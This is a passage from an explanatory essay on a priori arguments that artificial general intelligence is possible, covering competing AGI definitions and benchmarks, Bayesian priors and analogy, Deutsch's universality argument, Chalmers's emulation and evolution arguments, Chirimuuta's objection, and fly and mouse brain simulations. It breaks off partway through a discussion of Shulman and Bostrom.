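# Arguments from a priori plausibility about whether artificial general intelligence is possible

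## What does it mean to say that general AI is possible?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people have argued that AGI must be achievable, without pointing to any particular machine. They reason that human brains are physical, that evolution produced them without a plan, and that no known law of nature rules out building something that does the same work. Opponents reply that AGI is impossible, or possible only in a sense too weak to matter.

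The best-known early statement of the optimistic view is *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten people spend two months of the following summer working from the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and any other feature of intelligence, could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The four proposers had little evidence for this. They knew of partial results with networks of artificial neurons, and Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, but machines of the time had achieved little in language, abstraction or self-improvement, which the four wanted to study. Ideas about thinking machines were already old, as McCarthy later wrote in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987).

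Besides the conjecture, McCarthy and colleagues made two other claims in the proposal. They judged that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them. They also expected a well-chosen group to make a significant advance on at least one of their problems in one summer. A reader can accept the conjecture, doubt that anyone will ever write the programs, and reject the one-summer estimate. The claims that general AI is possible, that people can build it, and that they will do so by some date are therefore separate.

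### Which AGI?

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take the place of human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition stressed self-understanding, self-control and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. The term therefore had two meanings almost from the start, and it has since gained more.

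One current approach compares machines with people on tests of mental ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and give equal weight to ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. A total of 100 percent would be AGI. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 at 57 percent. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

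OpenAI's charter, which the blogger Simon Willison dates to April 2018, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how many of them make "most". The Remote Labor Index gives a rough measure of how well AI does paid digital work. According to the news site The Decoder, it consists of 240 freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, and human evaluators compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 the best agent then tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, completed about 16 percent of the projects to that standard. The best agent at the index's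 launch had completed 2.5 percent. Even a very high score would not show that AI can do most economically valuable work, because such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, while whole professions are not, as Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of machine reasoning, looks at learning instead. It follows the researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. The foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in small games without instructions. ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. In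 a setup that preserved the model's own reasoning from one request to the next, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96 percent of the levels. By this measure of learning efficiency, it had overtaken ordinary people. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals and so are far less complex than the real world.

Within about two months, one leading model beat the typical person at learning unfamiliar games, and another could finish roughly one paid freelance project in six. These were different models, so the comparison is loose. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, made a tighter comparison by testing one claim against several kinds of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held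 under definitions based on task performance, but failed under psychometric tests like those of Hendrycks and colleagues and under Chollet's learning standard. Under economic definitions it stayed undecided for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight by now. But the definitions still disagree because they measure different quantities, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another.

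People still use the term AGI without defining it. Two technology executives announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). Denials have the same weakness. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that anyone who rules out AGI forever has assumed some definition of it, whether or not they state it.

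Whether an existence proof shows that AGI is possible depends on how AGI is defined. An existence proof is an actual instance that shows a kind of thing to be possible, and in this debate the instance is nearly always the human brain. But an instance only proves that the abilities it has are possible. Well-educated adults exist, so a physical system with their abilities is certainly possible. Sarma and colleagues also list a much stricter definition, under which AGI must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which no living person does. Perhaps one machine could combine the abilities of thousands of separate experts, and this may even be a fairly easy step, but it needs its own argument.

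Burnell and colleagues' scheme allows both readings. They propose testing a system on ten mental faculties against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, and quite possibly no person has such a profile. The arguments from brains are strongest when "people" means ordinary educated adults.

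A system's generality is also separate from its ability. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Someone who defines AGI by generality alone can hold that it arrived several years ago. Under that definition, an argument that general AI is possible would be about systems that already exist.

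### Grades of possibility

"Possible" can mean logically possible or physically possible. A passenger train from London to New York is logically possible because its description contains no contradiction, whereas a train that both stops at and skips every station on its line is logically impossible. The London to New York train is also physically possible, since a tunnel of some 5,600 kilometres with a train in it would break no law of nature. If the train had to arrive in a hundredth of a second, it would be physically impossible, because light needs nearly twice as long to cover that distance.

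Technological feasibility, a further sense of "possible", means that people could build the thing with resources and knowledge they could obtain. A tunnel under a deep ocean with a volcanic ridge down the middle may well not be feasible in this sense, and even if it is, no train will run through it in 2030.

Each of these grades of possibility implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. A working train would show that the tunnel was feasible, compatible with physics and free of contradiction, but showing that physics allows the tunnel would not show that anyone could build it. Likewise, a proof that AGI is physically impossible would end the discussion, while all the engineering would remain to be done after a proof that it is physically possible.

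The arrival of AGI can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it enters widely used products, and when it begins to change economies and societies. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. The wording of a question can matter as much. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In the same survey, the median answer for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later.

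### The argument in four steps

An a priori plausibility argument about AGI starts from general principles and background knowledge, without using data on how AI systems perform. McCarthy and colleagues could offer one in 1955 because it needed no test results. This sense of "a priori" is looser than the one philosophers usually use, in which a claim is a priori if someone could know it without relying on experience, as with a truth of arithmetic. Hardly any argument about AGI meets that stricter standard. For example, the background knowledge includes the fact that thought depends on the brain, which people learned from injuries, surgery and experiments, and the fact that brains evolved, which they learned from fossils and living species.

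"Plausibility" also has two senses, which the philosopher Paul Bartha distinguishes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Calling an untested claim plausible may mean that it has a certain degree of probability, or only that there are sufficient grounds to take it seriously and investigate it, without assigning it a probability. Bartha warns that it is hard to translate from one sense into the other. An argument may therefore justify considering AGI, or funding research on it, without showing how probable it is.

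Most arguments that AGI is possible have the same basic steps, even when some of the steps are unstated. The table lists the steps and gives an invented probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold | Product so far | Claim reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence exists in nature | 99% | 99% | An existence proof |
| A machine could reproduce what produces it | 90% | 89% | General AI is physically possible |
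| People can find out how | 70% | 62% | People can build it |
| They will do so by a chosen date | 50% | 31% | It will arrive by then |

Almost nobody disputes that general intelligence exists in nature, although the evidence comes from one species. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes people as "our only proof point of general intelligence". A machine would have to reproduce whatever produces that intelligence in different materials, and the usual argument that this is possible is that a computer could simulate a brain. Whether people can find out how to build such a machine depends on researchers' cleverness, their tools, and the money and energy available to them. General intelligence evolved without leaving them instructions. The claim that they will succeed has no definite content until somebody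 gives a date. Even "eventually", which sets a very loose deadline, assumes that research continues.

With these numbers, an almost certain first step leads to a conclusion that is more likely false than true. Making the first step completely certain would raise the result only from 31.2 to 31.5 percent, while raising the probability of success by the chosen date from 50 to 90 percent would raise it to 56 percent. Further argument that brains exist would therefore do very little to change a sceptic's mind about AGI by 2040. Nor can the sceptic use doubts about 2040 to show that AGI is physically impossible, since an 89 percent probability that it is possible is consistent with a 31 percent probability that it arrives by then.

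Chains like this can also mislead by being too pessimistic. Each probability must assume that the earlier steps hold, or the same doubt gets counted twice. Splitting an argument into enough steps can also make its conclusion look very unlikely, since twenty steps at 90 percent each multiply to only 12 percent. And AGI could arrive even if a step in the argument fails. Calculators multiply without copying the way people do it, and general AI might likewise work without reproducing anything in the brain. The 31 percent is the chance that every step of this argument holds, so the chance of AGI by the chosen date is at least that high.

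### Prior probability and Bayes' rule

What an argument of this kind can supply, at best, is a prior probability: the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking the evidence under discussion into account. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising it. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. P(H | E) is the probability of the claim given the evidence.

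Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the Atlantic tunnel is feasible. A crew then digs a short trial section under the deep seabed, and it holds. She thinks the trial had a 60 percent chance of succeeding if the whole tunnel is feasible and 20 percent if it isn't. The numerator of the formula is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. The denominator adds 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14, for a total of 0.32. Her new probability is 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or about 56 percent.

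Her colleague also treats success as three times likelier if the tunnel is feasible, but he started at 1 percent, so the same calculation takes him to about 3 percent. Both reasoned correctly, and they end far apart only because they started far apart. A long run of evidence would eventually bring them together. After a single trial section, their conclusions depend mostly on their priors, so it is worth asking where a prior for AGI comes from and whether it deserves any trust.

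It follows from the formula that evidence equally likely whether the claim is true or false doesn't change the claim's probability, however striking the evidence is. It also follows that a fact used to set the prior can't be counted again as evidence. For example, someone who starts with a high probability of AGI because brains exist can't then raise it by citing the existence of brains.

### When an analogy is worth something

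Many of these arguments compare computers with brains, engineers with evolution, or the search for general AI with searches for other things that nobody had yet seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the common form of such arguments: two things are alike in certain known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other has that feature too, or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

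Two of the encyclopedia's examples show the range. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds structurally similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and trials in animals and then in people showed that it was an effective painkiller. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid compared the Earth with the other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on their axes, and several have moons. Reid cautiously concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they might have inhabitants.

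Reid's list is longer, but it is much weaker evidence. A drug's chemical structure strongly affects what it does in the body, whereas having a moon, as far as Reid could tell, has no particular connection to having inhabitants. Counting resemblances is therefore a poor way to judge an analogy, and a closer resemblance can even make the argument weaker. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold is bad for life, so the Antarctic microbes are weaker evidence for life on Mars today than for life there in that warmer period.

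Bartha's own test has two parts. In the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature that the argument carries over. There must also be no critical difference, meaning that nothing known about the new case would stop the same connection from holding there. The philosopher Mary Hesse required the connection to be causal. Bartha finds that too strict, and Benjamin Franklin's reasoning about lightning in 1749 shows why. Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment to test this. His argument was good even though it relied on a strong correlation with no known cause.

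According to the encyclopedia, nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for analogical inference, so each analogy has to be judged on its details. It also helps to consider how much the conclusion claims. An analogy may be good enough to show that general AI deserves investigation but far too weak to support a prediction of when it will arrive.

Bartha's test rules out the weakest arguments from the similarity between brains and computers. Both are physical and run on electrical signals, but the same is true of a doorbell. The relevant similarity would be in whatever makes a brain intelligent. If that is the way the brain processes information, a computer could have it too, and the differences in material don't matter. If it is something in the chemistry of living cells that no program can reproduce, the difference is critical, and other similarities don't make up for it. Neuroscience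 has not yet fully explained which features of the brain make it intelligent. Defenders of machine intelligence have therefore looked for an argument that doesn't need that explanation, and many of them have found one in physics.

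## Do the laws of physics imply that a thinking machine can be built?

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who pioneered quantum computing, thinks the laws of physics imply that a thinking machine can be built. In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form, he wrote that AGI must be possible because computation is universal.

A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, if it has the right program and enough time and memory. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop qualifies, which is why one machine can run a flight simulator, a spreadsheet and a chat program. Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, compares this with a car that folds up into a bicycle, folds out into an aeroplane and also works as a submarine. Deutsch extends universality from computers to physical objects in general, and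 his argument then runs as follows:

1. The brain is a physical object, so whatever it does, it does under the laws of physics.
2. A universal computer can emulate anything that physical objects do under those laws, in as much detail as anyone wants, given enough time and memory.
3. Some program would therefore make a universal computer emulate a brain.
4. Thinking is one of the things that brains do, so a computer running that program would think.

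This argument doesn't require anyone to know how the brain thinks. In principle, a program could simulate the brain molecule by molecule, and that would reproduce its thinking as well. Deutsch doesn't recommend building AGI this way, but the argument lets him claim that AGI is possible before anyone has a theory of intelligence.

Deutsch also uses universality to answer John Searle, a philosopher who noted that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems, and who suspected that the computer was just the latest metaphor. Deutsch replies that universality follows from the known laws of physics, so it is not a metaphor. The weakest point in the argument is the claim that universality follows from those laws.

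### The mathematical thesis and the physical one

Step 2 is a form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical process to any chosen accuracy. Copeland and Shagrir point out in *Physical Computability Theses* that many people have confused it with an older thesis in mathematics, which has much better support.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each tried to define what a person can calculate by following rules. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of instructions. The mathematical Church–Turing thesis is that such a machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a finite list of clear instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the evidence for the thesis is compelling. Nobody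 has found a counterexample, and the quite different definitions of computability that logicians proposed in the 1930s all turned out to cover the same functions.

But the Church–Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by following instructions with pencil and paper. It doesn't cover physical systems such as hurricanes, or what brains do when people aren't following instructions. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the most prominent arguments that use the thesis to argue that the mind works by computation, and found them unsound.

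The physical thesis comes in several strengths. Copeland and Shagrir's modest version, which covers only computing devices, is that a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computer can. Every computer built so far is consistent with this version. Theorists have designed machines that would violate it, for instance by letting a computer run forever while an observer near a huge rotating black hole receives the result within a finite time. Nobody has shown that such a machine could be built and would work reliably.

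Deutsch's argument requires the bold version, which covers every finite physical system, whether or not it computes anything. For any such system, any time *t* and any margin of error ε > 0, there must be a program whose output is within ε of the system's state at *t*. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more cautious account, in which how closely a computer can approximate a process depends on how the process behaves, how much people know about it and how much computing power they have.

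Deutsch later said that he had proved universality in the 1980s (the line is from the longer version of his essay, as quoted in the LessWrong forum post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*). His original paper, *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985), is more cautious. It proposed as a principle of physics that one machine could simulate every finite physical system perfectly. Deutsch noted that Turing's machine cannot do this in classical physics, because a classical object can be in a continuous range of states, while the machine's possible inputs, though infinite in number, form a list of separate items. He then described a universal quantum computer and argued that its ability to simulate every real, finite system was consistent with what physicists knew about the interactions in nature, which is a weaker claim than that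 this ability follows from known physics.

Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) objects that Deutsch's result concerned quantum computation, a broader notion than Turing's. This matters less than it seems to, because a quantum computer can do some computations much faster than an ordinary one but can't compute any function that an ordinary one can't. Nielsen found a larger gap in the argument, which is that thirty years after Deutsch's paper, nobody had derived the principle from the laws of physics, even after relaxing it to allow approximate simulation. Physicists had shown how quantum computers could efficiently simulate some simplified theories related to the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. But they had no complete analysis for general relativity, and no agreed theory of quantum gravity to simulate.

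Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody knows whether the bold thesis is true. They argue that it is false if the universe allows both unlimited memory and genuine randomness. There are infinitely more endless strings of 0s and 1s than programs to print them, so a truly random process that ran forever would almost certainly produce a string that no program could print.

For brains, though, most of the known exceptions don't matter. A brain produces a finite amount of behaviour in a lifetime, and for any finite string there is a program that prints it. An emulation doesn't have to reproduce a person's exact random fluctuations, only fluctuations of the same kind. Deutsch says in an aside in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that an AGI that used a random generator would still be an AGI if someone replaced the generator with a program that imitates randomness. Brains also don't contain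 black holes. The argument can therefore drop the bold thesis and assume only that a computer can simulate warm, wet tissue well enough to preserve its abilities.

A critic who rejects this narrower assumption has to claim, as the physicist Roger Penrose does, that the brain depends on some process that no computer can approximate. Deutsch reports that he and most researchers in quantum computation find such proposals implausible as an explanation of the brain's unusual abilities. New evidence from neuroscience could overturn that judgement. Physics makes it likely, but does not prove, that a computer could emulate a brain.

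Conscious Entities also suggests relying on the brain as proof that a physical system can think, which requires no theory of computation. But thinking might depend on living tissue. If universality holds, it doesn't, and a programmable computer could also think.

A proof of universality would also be of little use to an engineer, because it only shows what a computer could do "given enough time and memory". A full description of 300 interacting quantum particles, each with two basic states, can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A conventional computer could simulate those particles in principle, but nobody could build one with enough memory to do it by storing every number. A quantum computer would avoid this problem, and simulating a brain may well not require that level of detail.

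### Is everything that no law forbids achievable?

Deutsch has a separate argument from physical possibility to technological feasibility. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), he proposes to rewrite physics as a theory of which transformations something can cause and which nothing can. He defines a transformation as possible if the laws of nature set no limit short of perfection on how accurately something could cause it and retain the ability to cause it again. He holds that people can achieve anything possible in this sense if they have the right knowledge.

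Suppose some transformation broke no law of nature, yet nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew. Every attempt would fail, and this would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the transformation would be forbidden after all. Therefore, if people can't achieve a given result, either a law forbids it or they don't know how.

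However, people need materials, energy and time as well as knowledge. Deutsch remarks that the simplest device for making a single Higgs particle out of hydrogen may be an accelerator kilometres across. One can include these limits in the task by asking, for example, whether people could create AGI within a century using the energy available on Earth. The principle then guarantees that either a law forbids this or people could do it with the right knowledge, but it doesn't establish which. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the knowledge, and physicists who reasoned from the absence of a prohibition have had mixed success.

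In the same 2012 essay in which he said AGI must be possible, Deutsch wrote that the attempt to create it had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. In his view, nobody then was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. These positions are consistent, because he based the possibility of AGI on physics and blamed the lack of progress on bad philosophy. He thought researchers had misunderstood how minds create knowledge. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses, and that nobody had worked out how to program this.

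He also thought the missing knowledge might be small, perhaps a single idea. People can create explanations and apes can't, he argued, so the information needed must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This inference is shaky because a short stretch of DNA can have a large effect by relying on everything the rest of the genome already builds, and a programmer starting from nothing would have to supply that too.

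Deutsch's demanding definition of AGI helps explain his claim of "no progress whatever", which looks odd beside recent results such as GPT-6 Astra's on unfamiliar games. Under this definition, an AGI must have every cognitive ability characteristic of people, and he cares most about the ability to create new explanations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* he argued that developers had improved chess programs by confining them ever more narrowly to promising moves, whereas an AGI must be free to change its goals or refuse to play. He also thought that training a program to meet a testable objective was the wrong way to create an AGI. *Knowledge Creation and AI*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's undated summary of a talk he gave, reports that he called AGI inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it was imminent. Because he rejects benchmarks, benchmark scores can't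 refute his claim that nothing has improved, but the claim is also hard to check without them.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers uses the same idea in an argument that comes with a deadline, though a loose one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI if "people" means ordinary adults. To emulate a brain, for him, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce the approximate patterns of its behaviour. The argument has three premises:

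1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long (within centuries), unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it. He set the argument out as premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to choose which premise to deny.

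A "machine" in the first premise is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every organ other than the brain seems to be a machine in this sense. Anyone who rejects the premise must hold that something in the brain does not work this way. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem in logic that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Another possibility is a strong form of dualism, in which a non-physical mind affects the brain in ways that nobody can copy. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this kind. He concedes that people know too little about the brain to consider the matter entirely settled.

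Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus object to the second premise, arguing that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial system doesn't have to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that follow no algorithm, but he allows that it is still a mechanical system, so engineers might build devices that use the same processes. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols, but his view allows for a mechanical brain that works in some other way, such as through networks of simple connected units.

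The reply works better against Dreyfus. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, so engineers are already using an approach that his objection did not rule out. Against Penrose, Chalmers can still conclude that AGI is physically possible, but he has to give up Deutsch's reason for it. If thought depends on an unknown physical process, no program on an ordinary computer will reproduce it, and engineers would first have to discover the process and learn to control it. The claim that people will build AGI within centuries would then be much less secure.

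Other critics doubted the second premise because emulating a brain might be too difficult. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries, including one by Arkady Plotnitsky, who suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers expected that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and the way those connections change. He allowed another century for whatever else inside neurons affects intelligence, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Some critics thought that AI would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that its builders could supply both, or could simulate the environment along with the brain.

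An opponent who denies the third premise must accept that an emulation is possible but insist that it would not be intelligent. Searle and the philosopher Ned Block argued that a system might reproduce all of a person's behaviour and still lack understanding or a mind. Chalmers disagrees with them, but for this argument he avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. A system that produced the outputs of a superb scientist would transform the world, whatever was going on inside it.

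For AGI, simulating thinking seems to be enough. A simulated mathematician who finds a proof has found a real proof, which can be printed and used outside the simulation, whereas a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But this doesn't establish whether the machine is conscious or understands anything.

The second premise also has a weakness unrelated to Penrose. It is about a capacity that people will actually have, but Chalmers supports it partly by saying that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, which is a claim about what is possible in principle. He also says that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. This is the right kind of evidence, but it doesn't show how much further they have to go.

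### What would copying a brain cost?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that the gap between principle and practice is where the argument fails. Philosophers call a process medium independent if it doesn't matter what carries it out. Morse code works equally well with flashes, sounds or marks on paper, because only the difference between short and long counts. Many defenders of machine intelligence say that thinking is like this too. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), asks for something stricter. A system's abilities are *practically* medium independent if a formal description of the system meets two conditions:

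- People could feasibly implement it in a fundamentally different material, with resources they can reasonably expect to have.
- It is rich enough to account for all the abilities that anyone has observed in the system.

She argues that no description of the brain meets both conditions. Artificial neural networks meet the first because they run on silicon, but they represent little more than the brain's electrical signalling. They leave out, for example, the chemistry that governs how connections change during learning, and they learn at very different rates from animals. A model that followed the relevant molecules might meet the second condition, but it would need too much computing power for anyone to simulate even one circuit, let alone a whole brain.

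She bases this expectation on evolution. Suppose someone signals with one arm. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm carries one bit of information. Counting every angle lets it carry far more, but the code then depends on having something that bends like an arm. Signalling efficiently means using as many properties of the material as possible, which makes the code harder to transfer to anything else. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution favoured efficiency. There was no evolutionary pressure to keep the brain's workings separate from its chemistry, as computer designers do so that software can run on any suitable hardware. Chirimuuta cites figures of about 17 watts for a human brain and about 2 million watts for a large computing cluster, roughly 120,000 times as much.

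This is a serious argument about efficiency, but it doesn't settle how much detail matters. Evolution may have produced many molecular mechanisms that efficiently strengthen or weaken connections between neurons. A programmer who only needs the change in strength might be able to replace them with a short equation. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail they can leave out. She cites Arkhipov and colleagues, whose extremely simplified model of part of the cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

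The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends heavily on how much detail the simulation must include. A human brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections. If a simulation updates one number for each connection a thousand times a second, it needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the fastest supercomputers can do more than 10¹⁸. If each connection instead involves a thousand molecular quantities that need updating a million times a second, the total rises to 10²³, which would take about 100,000 such supercomputers. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and nobody knows which is nearer the truth. Chirimuuta herself says that someone still has to estimate whether a simulation would need more energy than is available today or energy on a cosmic scale. Until then, "not feasible" is at most a reasonable forecast about digital copies of the brain.

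### How far has emulation come?

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Researchers then used such a map to simulate nearly the whole brain, with very simple model neurons that add up incoming signals and fire when the total is high enough. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help to start feeding. It also reproduced parts of the circuit for grooming.

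That result gives some support to the view that much of the chemistry can be left out, because the model left out nearly all of it. But the model is far from a full simulation of a fly. Predicting which neurons take part in a reflex is much easier than reproducing how an animal learns, chooses and behaves over its lifetime.

Work on mammals covers either a small piece of brain in great detail or a large piece in much less detail. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons in the same animal while it watched videos, so researchers can compare wiring with function. A mouse's whole brain has about 70 million neurons.

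Later that year a Japanese and American team used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. The team built the model from databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions, not from a complete scan of one animal. The simulation showed that a computer can handle a model of that size, but not that the model can do what a mouse can.

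A human brain is harder to simulate partly because it has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Another difficulty is that a wiring map shows which cells connect, but doesn't directly show how strongly each connection acts, how learning changes it, or how chemicals in the surrounding tissue affect it. Chirimuuta thinks these details matter, and a simulation that reproduced learning without most of them would be good evidence against her. The fly and mouse models don't yet provide that evidence. They do make Chalmers's second premise more credible than it was in 2010, though they support his "within centuries" much better than any claim about the next few years.

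### Does AGI need a copied brain?

Even if Chirimuuta is right about brains, AGI may not need to copy one. Her conclusion concerns *human-like* AGI, which she defines as a system that achieves all human abilities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's supposed algorithms on digital hardware. She allows that artificial neural networks may already process information in an "alien" way that people might want to call intelligence. She also does not rule out using synthetic biology to build AGI from living cells, although she considers this unrealistic at present.

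Chalmers never thought emulation was the only way to build AGI, either. He lists machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming as alternatives, and doubts only that direct programming will succeed. An AGI that worked in a thoroughly unhuman way wouldn't have to meet either of Chirimuuta's conditions.

This reply preserves the conclusion but weakens the argument for it. Emulation was appealing because it followed a blueprint known to work. Someone who says that AGI will work differently from a brain can't cite the brain as proof that their method will succeed. Emulation can still provide an upper limit on cost, because the cheapest way of making AGI would cost no more than copying a brain. If people couldn't afford to copy a brain, AGI might still be affordable by another method, but physics would give no assurance that such a method existed. Evolution might give that assurance,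 since it produced general intelligence without a blueprint.

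## Does the evolution of human intelligence show that engineers can produce it?

Evolution produced human intelligence over some four billion years, as random mutations created variety and natural selection preserved whatever helped organisms reproduce. Unlike evolution, engineers can plan, so perhaps they should be able to produce similar intelligence much faster.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that technology and evolution work in essentially the same way, by trying many possibilities, selecting the best and combining them. On this view, nobody should expect to find anything in nature that is too difficult for technology to design, so designing something as good as what nature does contain is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared AI with flight, which birds had shown to be possible before people managed it.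 He estimated that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years, and that machines might equal people by the next decade.

The reply *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), apparently by John McCarthy, objected that the AI ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power. Its author still thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Neither side doubted that people could build such a machine, but they disagreed about what was missing.

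Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.

As in his emulation argument, "before long" means within centuries. He suggested adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which makes the second more plausible and means most opponents have to attack the first. They could say that evolution had supernatural help, used processes no machine can copy, or was extraordinarily lucky, and most of the later debate has been about luck.

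### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, noticed that the argument comes in two versions. The first infers from evolution's success that the problem can't be too difficult:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
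4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

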